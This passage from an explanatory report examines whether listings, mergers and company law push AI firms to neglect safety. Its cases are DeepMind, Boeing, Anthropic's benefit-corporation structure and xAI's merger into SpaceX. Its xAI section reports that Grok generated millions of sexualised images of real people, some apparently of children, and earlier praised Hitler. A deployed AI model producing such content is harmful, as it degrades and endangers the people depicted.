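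*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* likewise links more analysts to fewer injuries, especially where a company's internal governance is weak. Managers also talked about safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts were present. This seems to contradict Caskey and Ozel, but both findings can hold because analysts set the forecasts that managers strain to meet and also ask awkward questions when something goes wrong.

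The studies also measure different changes. Gilje and Wittry studied the ownership of mines, where outsiders see little of the daily work. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* compared companies across many industries and found that listed ones attracted more attention. A listing therefore probably improves safety when it exposes a danger that outsiders can recognise, and worsens it when managers can hide the danger until after the company reports its results. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both findings better than a general claim that the stock market is good or bad for safety.

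### DeepMind under Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders had asked Google for two safety commitments: not to use their technology for military purposes, and to set up an ethics board.

Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence* (2019), published in The Economist's magazine *1843*, reported that the two companies had signed an agreement giving the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can) that DeepMind built. Google never published the names of the board's members. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) says that the board first met at SpaceX in 2015, and that Musk, who took part, decided afterwards that it was worthless. There is no public record of the board ever changing a decision.

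DeepMind's founders then sought more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's managers told staff so in spring 2021.

Once Google owned it, DeepMind had little power to bargain or to refuse Google's demands, because it depended on Google for money and computing power. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show that Alphabet, Google's parent company, waived a debt of £1.1 billion. Google's money also reduced the pressure to earn money quickly, so DeepMind could spend years on research without a product to sell, such as its work on AlphaFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

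Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have more than half of the votes at Alphabet and could have approved a different structure for DeepMind if they had wanted one. The failure of the talks therefore cannot be blamed on impatient shareholders. The founders' control protected them from other investors, but DeepMind still needed their approval.

A smaller promise failed at about the same time. DeepMind had set up a health division that worked with British hospitals, and a panel of independent reviewers to oversee it. In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the division's main product team would move to Google, and the panel ended.

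In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would speed up progress and presented the new laboratory, Google DeepMind, as a way to develop AI boldly and responsibly. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, became head of the combined laboratory. The merger gave one team more researchers and computing power and tied its work more closely to Google's products. It did not reduce the number of competing companies, since Google already owned both laboratories.

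The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay or block research papers that might help competitors. In February, Google had dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In March, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available several weeks before publishing the model card, which describes the model's safety tests. Google called that version experimental and said it had tested the model.

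The purchase does not explain all of this. OpenAI did not belong to a technology group when it released ChatGPT, and an independent DeepMind would have faced the same competition with less money. Google DeepMind also published a safety framework in May 2024 and still employs many safety researchers. The case shows more clearly that a promise offers little protection when the buyer controls the money and can replace the people who are supposed to enforce it. The military pledge and the ethics board rested on agreements that outsiders could not read or enforce.

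### Boeing after McDonnell Douglas

Boeing merged with its American rival McDonnell Douglas in August 1997, paying about $13 billion in its own shares. The case is relevant to whether a merger can change a company's priorities enough to make its products dangerous. It isn't evidence about the effects of listing, because Boeing had already been on the stock market for decades.

Many former employees and writers think the merger with McDonnell Douglas changed Boeing's culture. In *Flying Blind* (2021), Peter Robison argues that managers from McDonnell Douglas brought a focus on costs and the share price to a company that engineers had led. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and later ran Boeing, told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was run as a business instead of an engineering firm. Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle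 to Chicago in 2001, far from most of the engineers who designed its airliners. Between 2013 and 2019, it spent about $43 billion buying back its own shares.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus had begun selling the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its competing plane. The MAX had larger engines, placed further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in steep climbs. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly until the plane crashed, killing 346 people in total.

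In September 2020, the US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under pressure to save money and keep to its schedule. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong reason to play down what was new. It left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The committee also criticised the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of these employees reported possible undue pressure.

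These findings support the claim that commercial pressure contributed to the crashes, but they are much weaker evidence that the merger did. The committee's findings mostly concern what Boeing and the FAA did after 2011, fourteen years after the merger. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the first crash, including the reliance on one sensor and a badly calibrated replacement part. None concerned the merger.

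There are other reasons for doubt. Airbus also chose to put new engines on an old design, so that decision didn't require a change of culture at Boeing. Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive during both crashes, was an engineer who had joined Boeing in 1985. Boeing had serious design problems before the merger. American investigators concluded that faults in the rudder system of older 737s had probably caused crashes in 1991 and 1994 that killed 157 people.

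Boeing's merger may still have contributed to the accidents by making later managers more willing to accept commercial pressure. But competition with Airbus and weak oversight explain much of what happened, and no one can know how Boeing would have acted without the merger. The case therefore doesn't prove that mergers cause accidents.

Boeing's shares reached a record at the start of March 2019, four months after the first 737 MAX crash killed 189 people and nine days before the second crash. Investors had not treated the first crash as a sign of a deeper fault in the plane. They did punish the company after the second, when regulators around the world grounded the MAX. The direct costs of the crisis alone came to roughly $20 billion.

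### How far this applies to AI companies

The injuries in these studies were mostly to the companies' own workers. These injuries cost the employer money through compensation, lost working time and higher wages. A serious AI accident, such as a large cyberattack or the misuse of a model to make a weapon, would mainly hurt people who neither work for the company nor buy from it. Caskey and Ozel found that earnings targets were most strongly linked to injuries where injuries cost the employer least. If the same holds for AI, pressure to meet a forecast could affect precautions against harm to outsiders more than it affects workplace safety.

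Injuries are also common enough that a manager who cut safety spending could see the result fairly soon. The workplaces in the buyout study had almost seven injuries a year for every hundred employees before the buyouts. Catastrophes are rare, so a company may cut its precautions for years without seeing any harm. Cohn and colleagues recount that in the two years before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers removed the replacement of a pressure valve from draft budgets. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found in 2007 that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. So even if a listing did reduce ordinary injuries, that would be weak evidence that it reduced the risk of rare disasters.

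The evidence on investment applies least well to frontier AI companies, because the largest listed companies didn't show underinvestment. Frontier AI companies are also spending heavily on computing power, so they are hardly investing too little overall. They could still neglect safety in favour of capabilities, but Asker and colleagues did not measure how companies divide their budgets.

Bernstein's result about inventors seems more relevant, since AI companies depend on fairly few researchers, who can easily find work elsewhere. Anthropic's employees can become rich enough to leave, as the inventors in his sample could. But Anthropic's employees could have found other jobs or sold some of their shares privately before the listing, so its additional effect may be smaller.

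Closer scrutiny would probably help less at Anthropic and OpenAI than it did in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, because journalists already followed both companies closely while they were private. Analysts and inspectors can count injuries, but they can't easily tell whether four more weeks of testing would have found a dangerous flaw in a model. The coal mines may be the better comparison on this point, since their managers also knew much more than shareholders.

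The buyout study weakly supports Altman's claim that certain safety decisions are easier in a private company. But the companies that became safer had been bought by owners who monitored them closely, and a company that stays private may not have such an owner. Nothing suggests, either, that private-equity firms would be as careful about harm that never costs them money.

Boeing is the closest case in terms of who gets hurt, because most of the people who died were passengers. But investigators could trace the fault to the company unusually easily, since they had flight recorders, the wreckage and a known manufacturer. Boeing also needed a regulator to certify the plane before it could sell it, and even that check failed to catch the effects of the pressure to hurry. AI companies, by contrast, largely decide for themselves whether a new model is ready.

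## Must a listed AI company put profit first?

American company law doesn't require the directors of a listed company to always choose whatever earns shareholders the most. It gives them much more freedom than that, including some room to delay an AI model for safety when the delay may not pay for itself. Directors' duties come from the law of the state where the company is incorporated, and a listing doesn't change them. Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are all Delaware corporations. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its shareholders must arbitrate their claims.

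### How much an ordinary company may spend on safety

Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, not a public benefit corporation. Its directors must seek to maximise the company's value "over the long-term for the benefit of the stockholders", according to a 2024 judgment quoted in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). They may look after customers, staff or the public only as a means to that end. But directors still have wide discretion to adopt safety measures, because most of these can plausibly protect the company's long-term sales and reputation.

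Delaware courts also avoid second-guessing directors. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the decision. The court then upholds the decision if it had any rational business purpose, even if it turned out badly.

In the earlier invented example, four more weeks of testing cost a private company $2 billion in profit and saved it $0.8 billion in expected losses. An ordinary board that wanted to wait could argue that an accident would cost the company more than estimated, or that the tests would reduce the risk further. Both estimates are uncertain, so a court would have little reason to object. The board would be in legal trouble only if it accepted the estimates and openly gave up $1.2 billion of the shareholders' money to protect the public.

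Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, directors who together controlled the classified-advertising site craigslist, offered most advertisements free as a service to the community. eBay owned about 28 per cent of the shares. To protect their way of running the site, even after their deaths, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute the stake of anyone who bought too many shares. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company disputes, cancelled the plan. It held that directors of a for-profit company cannot adopt a policy that openly aims not to maximise the company's value for shareholders. But it did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements. The decision therefore restricts the reasons directors can give, and how far they can go to shut out other shareholders, more than it restricts their everyday choices.

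An investor who owns shares in every large AI company might want each of them to slow down, but cannot demand it from the directors of any one company. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that Meta's directors should consider investors who also own the rest of the market and lose when Meta profits at other companies' expense. The Court of Chancery dismissed his claim in 2024, in the judgment quoted above, because a company's directors owe their duties to its shareholders as owners of that company.

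Delaware law also requires directors to take some minimum care over safety. They must make a good-faith effort to learn about serious risks and respond to warnings, and they may not knowingly break a safety law for profit. After the two 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to monitor the safety of its planes. The court let the suit go ahead in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. An AI company's board that never asked what its models could do might face a similar claim. But the duty is mainly to pay attention, so directors who heard the warnings, discussed them and lawfully released the model anyway would probably not be liable.

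Directors have less freedom when they sell the company. Under *Revlon* (1986), a decision of Delaware's Supreme Court, directors who are selling control of an ordinary company must seek the highest price reasonably available. They could not choose a lower bid just because the buyer would be more careful with AI. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer, even if they had thought him unfit to run the company, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. This may overstate the rule, since Delaware courts have let boards refuse high bids to keep a company independent.

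### The three interests in a public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Section 365 of the current law, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires directors to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. It does not rank the three or explain how to compare them. In the invented example, a board could openly decide that saving society $4 billion justified losing $2 billion in profit, or it could decide that the saving did not justify the loss.

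A public benefit corporation writes its own statement of public benefit, and the wording affects what its directors can justify. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2021 charter promised to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Later versions changed the goal to humanity's long-term benefit. Under both wordings, developing AI is part of the public benefit. A board could therefore argue that an early release serves the public as well as shareholders, especially if it believed that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. It would still have to consider the people the model might harm, because directors must weigh their interests separately from the public benefit.

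A charter can also go further than the law requires. Under OpenAI's charter, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security matters, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* OpenAI adopted this charter in October 2025 as part of a restructuring it had agreed with two state attorneys general. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes only the general duty to balance the three interests.

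### What protects the directors

The law protects directors' balancing decisions much as the business judgment rule does. A director meets the duty to the company and its shareholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The same test applies whether the board delays a model or releases it.

Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would also do so at an ordinary company. Dario Amodei can therefore vote on a model release as a disinterested director despite his large stake in Anthropic. A personal interest that other shareholders do not share, such as a side deal with a customer waiting for the model, could remove the protection.

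Directors also face little risk of paying damages personally. A Delaware company's charter can free them from damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Failing to balance the three interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A shareholder who won would therefore usually get, at most, a court order changing the decision.

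### Reporting, and giving up the status

At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so Anthropic could report how many safety tests it ran without saying whether it had released a model before the testers were satisfied. The company does not have to publish the statement or have it checked independently unless its charter or bylaws require it.

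A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required the holders of two-thirds of the voting shares to approve either adopting or leaving the status. Delaware removed this requirement in 2020. Now the board has to propose the change, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting power have to approve it, unless the charter requires more. Anthropic's founders have a majority of the votes on most matters, so under the general rule they could approve the change without any outside shareholder. But they could not start the process alone, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors who would have to propose it.

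### Who can sue, and how many shares it takes

Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the outstanding shares. In a listed company, they must together own the lesser of 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million on the day they sue. The $2 million threshold is the lower one for any listed company worth more than $100 million.

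At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Two per cent of its roughly 13.2 billion outstanding shares would be 264 million shares, worth about $21.9 billion. The listing therefore cut the holding required to sue by a factor of about 11,000. A hundred investors with 241 shares each could bring the suit together. The number of shares needed falls as the price rises, to about 20,600 at the first day's closing price of $97.17.

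| Anthropic | Shares needed to sue | Value of the holding |
|---|---|---|
| Private, at its May valuation of $965 billion | 2 per cent | $19.3 billion |
| Listed, at the offer price of $83 | About 24,100 | $2 million |
| Listed, at the first day's close of $97.17 | About 20,600 | $2 million |

Many Anthropic employees could probably meet the threshold on their own, since their average holding is worth far more than $2 million. However, individual holdings may vary widely, and unexercised options do not count as shares.

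A person hurt by an AI model's cyberattack cannot sue the directors for balancing the three interests badly. The law gives directors no duty to members of the public based on the stated benefit or on harm to their interests. Without this limit, customers, employees, neighbours and campaigners could all sue over the same decision and demand opposite things. A victim may still be able to sue the company for damages, and regulators can enforce applicable safety laws. Investors can also sue if the company misled them about its precautions.

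Shareholders are unlikely to sue a board for giving the public's interests too little weight, since they would have to pay lawyers to argue for a decision that may reduce the value of their own shares. But some might want to, such as investors with shares in all the leading AI companies, and a charitable foundation could buy $2 million of stock so that it could sue. Such a plaintiff would usually have to bring the claim on the company's behalf. To do that, it must have owned shares when the board made the decision, and it must either ask the board to sue or show why the board could not judge that request fairly. A suit may also come too late, because a model can reach millions of people before the first hearing.

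### What the courts have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled that a public benefit corporation's directors failed to balance the three interests. The closest case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which the Court of Chancery decided in July 2026, concerned financing rather than safety. According to Greco and Guarnera, MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, was running short of cash in early 2025. A committee of independent directors looked for other offers, then accepted new financing from two existing lenders, whose combined stake rose from about 25 per cent of the common shares to nearly 85 per cent. Other shareholders sued, arguing that under *Revlon* the committee should have sought the best price.

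The court held that *Revlon* does not apply to public benefit corporations, because a duty to seek only the highest price conflicts with the duty to balance three interests. It dismissed the suit under the law's protection for directors. The plaintiffs had accepted that the committee members were independent and disinterested, and challenged only the search for better offers. They did not claim that the committee had neglected the public benefit or the people the deal affected. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that this was the first Chancery decision to address the balancing test in a change of control.

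The decision gives the board of a benefit corporation that owns an AI laboratory good grounds to accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer. It gives much less guidance on whether a court would stop a sale to a reckless buyer. The court left open whether it might examine such sales more closely than other decisions, by asking whether the directors had balanced the competing interests reasonably.

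### How earlier listed benefit corporations fared

Few public benefit corporations offer a useful precedent for AI companies. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations that trade publicly or plan to soon. Most are far smaller than Anthropic, and their public benefits seldom conflict as sharply with their profits. The eyewear maker Warby Parker, for example, promotes access to eye care, which also helps it sell glasses.

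Listed public benefit corporations have varied widely as investments. The university operator Laureate Education was the first to list, in 2017. Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, listed as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation in 2021 with nearly all votes cast in favor, so investors don't always object to the form. The insurer Lemonade listed at $29 a share in July 2020, rose above $180 within seven months and fell below $15 in 2022. The shoemaker Allbirds listed at $15 in November 2021 and was below $1 by early 2024, and the indoor-farming company AppHarvest went bankrupt in 2023. Many ordinary companies that listed in 2020 and 2021 did just as badly, so these falls are poor evidence against the legal form.

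There is even less evidence on whether the status makes a listed company give up profit for its public benefit. None of these companies is known to have withheld a very profitable product because of the balancing duty, and no shareholder is known to have forced one to withhold such a product.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, shows why a company with a social mission might avoid benefit corporation status. It listed in 2015 as an ordinary company with a certificate from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental practices. Etsy had to become a benefit corporation to keep the certificate, but decided against it in 2017, partly because of legal uncertainty, CNA reports. Earlier that year, an activist investor had pressed Etsy to cut costs and the board had replaced the chief executive, so commercial pressure may also have contributed to the decision.

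### Permission to wait, but no order to

Lawyers broadly agree that directors of a public benefit corporation may accept a large loss for safety. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that they "can and must" balance shareholders' interests with those of the people the company affects and with its stated public benefit. According to CNA, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its board may not settle conflicts in their favour. A shareholder who sued over a three-month delay in releasing a model would therefore have a weak case if the board had studied the risks and had no conflict of interest.

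But a board that released the same model after studying the same test results would probably win too. Under the rule as Wachtell Lipton summarizes it, directors must consider the public but don't have to put it first. Anthropic's 318-page prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but it also warns that the company may not achieve that purpose. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told La Nación that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly", and asked whether competition from less restricted Chinese models might lead American companies to relax their safeguards.

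Directors' own incentives may push them towards a release. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, 2020) argues that directors who are appointed by investors and whose pay depends on the share price will favour shareholders, whatever they promise everyone else. The paper is about ordinary companies, and Anthropic's trust may weaken this incentive because investors do not appoint the directors it chooses.

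In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard agree that people appointed to protect a mission may do too little, but warn that they may also do too much and damage the mission itself. Their example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it gave independent directors, who chose their own successors, power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence because they thought selling there was inconsistent with that mission. The decision led to boycotts, lawsuits and a fall in Unilever's value, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

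The directors had made permanent the very sales they wanted to end. They could do little about it because Unilever still controlled the company's operations and finances. An AI company's board could withhold a model without an owner's cooperation, so the comparison is loose. Fried and Reiter accept that such arrangements might work elsewhere. But they doubt that caution at one or two companies would do society much good, because less cautious rivals would take the business those companies gave up. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

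## What changed at xAI when it became part of SpaceX?

The merger changed xAI's finances far more than it changed who was in charge. Elon Musk ran xAI before the merger in February 2026, and he controls SpaceX now. But xAI no longer has to find new investors every few months, because SpaceX can pay for xAI's computing with Starlink's profits, loans and the money it raised in June. The merger can't have caused most of the known weaknesses in xAI's safety work, because they existed before it.

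### An all-share deal between two Musk companies

SpaceX paid for xAI in its own shares. Investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, and some executives could take $75.46 per share in cash instead, according to GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*. The cash price is consistent with the value of just under $527 per SpaceX share reported in The Decoder's *Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company. SpaceX split each of its shares into five in May, so one old xAI share became about 0.72 SpaceX shares, worth almost $97 at the June offer price.

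Musk was on both sides of this deal. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) notes that no investment bank gave a fairness opinion (an outside judgement on whether the price is fair to shareholders) and that the companies did not consult all their investors. If the $250 billion price was too high, SpaceX's other shareholders paid for it. They also took on a business that Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described two days later as burdened with billions of dollars of debt and facing growing scrutiny from regulators.

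Musk's other companies were investing in xAI before the merger. In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX would invest $2 billion, according to CNA's *Musk suggests Tesla investor vote on xAI investment, rules out merger*. Tesla disclosed a $2 billion investment in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The merger turned Tesla's stake into almost 19 million SpaceX shares, less than 1 per cent of the company.

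SpaceX acquired xAI through a reverse triangular merger. In this structure, the buyer sets up an empty subsidiary, which merges into the target and disappears. The target survives as a subsidiary of the buyer and keeps its contracts, debts and lawsuits. *Elon Musk's $1.25 Trillion SpaceX-xAI Merger Reportedly Designed to Protect IPO Timeline*, which relies on Reuters, says this helps protect SpaceX from investigations and lawsuits over X. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer quoted by MEXC, said the target's earlier liabilities don't necessarily pass to the parent.

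This could weaken the incentive to be careful. Someone who wins damages for harm done by Grok can collect from xAI, but not automatically from its much richer parent. The protection is incomplete, however. SpaceX's shareholders own all of xAI, so a large judgment against xAI would still lower the value of their shares. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries also guarantees three leases of computing equipment on which xAI's subsidiaries owe about $20.2 billion in total, according to the prospectus SpaceX filed shortly before the listing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

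The merger could increase some fines because, according to the filing, regulators increasingly base them on a company's worldwide revenue. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the maximum fine is 6 per cent of yearly turnover. For 2025, that would be about $190 million if the European Commission counted only the AI business, which includes X, and about $1.1 billion if it counted all of SpaceX.

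### Who pays for Grok

SpaceX reports three businesses separately: Space, which builds and launches rockets; Connectivity, which is mainly Starlink; and AI, which covers Grok, X and the data centres. It prepares its accounts as if the companies had always been one, so the 2025 figures show what xAI and SpaceX earned and spent before they merged.

| Business | Revenue, 2025 | Operating result, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Operating result, January–March 2026 | Capital spending, January–March 2026 |
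|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion | −$0.7 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Connectivity | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion | −$2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |

AI accounted for 61 per cent of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025 and 76 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Connectivity's operating profit would have covered about 70 per cent of the AI business's operating loss in 2025 but less than half of it in the first quarter, before any spending on new data centres. Starlink can therefore pay for only part of Grok's costs. SpaceX also had a $20 billion short-term bridge loan, which it must repay or replace by September 2027 unless the lenders extend it.

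The June listing relieved this shortage. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion before fees, enough for almost three years of capital spending on AI at the first quarter's rate. xAI's last funding round as a separate company raised $20 billion, enough for less than eight months at that rate. The merger largely freed xAI from having to impress new investors with its launches.

SpaceX also loses little if a new Grok model arrives late. The whole AI business, including advertising on X, brought in $818 million in the first quarter. Losing all of that revenue for a month would have cost SpaceX about $270 million, or 6 per cent of its revenue for the quarter. Since May, the AI business has rented computing capacity to Anthropic, and this income doesn't depend on when the next Grok is ready. In the third quarter SpaceX made a net profit of $4.4 billion, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk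 Says SpaceX-Tesla Merger Has Merit* (2026).

If xAI hurries a release today, it is probably because Musk wants to catch up with rivals or worries about the share price, not because the company needs the cash. The share price could matter a good deal because SpaceX told investors that AI makes up most of the market it could serve, and a visibly weak Grok would make that claim harder to believe.

### xAI's safety record before the merger

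xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation under the law of Nevada. This status required it to publish a report on its effects on society every year and have an outsider assess them, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. On paper, that was stricter than Delaware's rule, which asks for a statement every two years and no outside check. But xAI gave up the status on 9 May 2024, almost two years before SpaceX bought it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. The change attracted so little attention that xAI's own lawyers still called it a benefit corporation in a court filing a year later.

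In the same month, at a summit in Seoul, xAI joined other AI companies in promising to publish a safety framework. It released a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish the document within three months. It published the final version on 20 August, more than three months late.

That framework set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests xAI meant to block, such as those for help with biological weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. xAI reported a rate of 43 per cent for Grok 4 and 49 per cent for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, so the newer model only narrowly met a lenient limit.

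xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. The day before, Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the missing card, though both worked for competitors. xAI published it six weeks later, together with the final framework.

Outside assessments from that year were poor. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Musk has donated, gave xAI a D in its AI Safety Index in July 2025 and again in December. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, gave xAI 18 per cent, below Anthropic's 35 per cent and OpenAI's 33 per cent. Such ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, so they may underrate a company that does more safety work than it discloses. But The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which suggests that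 xAI did little undisclosed safety work.

The worst failure began in late December 2025, when people on X started asking Grok to undress women in photographs that others had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CNN reported that three members of xAI's safety staff, including the head of product safety, had left in the preceding weeks.

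xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users and then, in mid-January, blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily cut off access to Grok. Britain's media regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations in January. SpaceX completed the merger on 2 February, so it bought xAI in the middle of this scandal and cannot have caused it.

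### After the merger

The clearest change after the February merger was how quickly xAI's founders left. Of the eleven people who started the company with Musk, four had left or stepped back before the merger, over roughly a year and a half. The other seven left in the two months after it, the last of them at the end of March, according to Business Insider.

The merger may have contributed to these departures, since it replaced shares in a start-up with shares in a much larger company that was about to list. In Bernstein's study, too, many skilled inventors left once their companies went public. But xAI's founders left months before they could have sold their new shares on an exchange. Musk was also reorganising the company and was dissatisfied with its progress, particularly in coding. On 12 March he wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it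 from the foundations. He did not mention safety in that remark. Rebuilding xAI could make it safer, but the company has also lost all its original technical leaders, who might have objected to a release.

In mid-February, The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org" at xAI. This person may hold a grudge and could not have seen much of xAI under SpaceX, so the remark mostly describes the company before the merger.

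By June, SpaceX had evidently chosen to keep the xAI products most likely to cause trouble, despite knowing the risk. In its filing, SpaceX said that Grok still offered a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, and warned investors that these bring a higher risk of explicit, exploitative or non-consensual content. It also listed investigations in several countries, including one that Ireland's data protection regulator opened in February, and described safeguards such as automatic filters, human review and age controls.

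Any improvement since February might have causes other than the merger. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. The law would have applied to xAI as an independent company too.

SpaceX's working methods might eventually change xAI. In the filing, the company describes a process called "The Algorithm", in which engineers question every requirement, delete whatever they can and then speed up what remains. It also says that it learns by flying new hardware as often as possible. This approach has worked well for rockets, partly because the Federal Aviation Administration generally has to license each launch and can attach safety conditions. No American agency has to approve a new version of Grok. If xAI learned from its failures in the same way, users and the people they target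 would suffer much of the harm. But xAI was already moving quickly before the merger, and brought the first part of its Colossus data centre into use in 122 days.

### Musk's votes

SpaceX has two main kinds of shares. The Class A shares that it sold to the public carry one vote each, and the Class B shares carry ten. On 1 May 2026, Musk held 12.3 per cent of Class A and 93.6 per cent of Class B, giving him 85.1 per cent of the votes. The listing reduced this to about 82 per cent, according to Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026), which cites Fortune. His share of the company's value is roughly 48 per cent.

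Both figures include 1.3 billion Class B shares that SpaceX granted Musk this year as performance pay. He hasn't earned them yet, but he can already vote them, and they carry about a fifth of all the votes. He would keep control without them, since he would still have had about 81 per cent of the votes in May.

Class B holders also elect 51 per cent of the directors by themselves, rounded up, which meant five of the eight seats at the listing. Musk also chooses the other three as long as he has a majority of all the votes. Only a majority of Class B can remove him as chairman or chief executive, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

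Musk would keep this control even if he sold most of his stake. A Class B share becomes an ordinary Class A share when its owner sells it. On the May figures, other people held about 384 million Class B shares. If they kept them all, Musk would need only slightly more than that number, about 3 per cent of the company, to keep electing most of the board. He would then bear little of the loss if an accident halved the share price, but he could still decide which models to release. Class B shares keep their ten votes when they pass to certain relatives and family trusts, and the filing gives no end date for the extra votes, so Musk's heirs could inherit control of a frontier AI laboratory.

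As a controlled company, SpaceX doesn't need a majority of independent directors, but by the board's own count, five of its eight directors were independent at the listing. One of the five is Donald Harrison, a senior executive at Google, which competes with xAI. SpaceX does use its exemption from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the committee that sets pay and picks board candidates. Antonio Gracias sits on that committee, and his investment firm, Valor, leases computing equipment to xAI. xAI's subsidiaries paid Valor $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026.

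The exchange still requires an audit committee of independent directors. SpaceX's committee started with two members, Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson, and will review future deals between the company and its insiders. The filing describes no committee for AI safety. The full board oversees risk, while managers under Musk handle it day to day.

### What other shareholders can do

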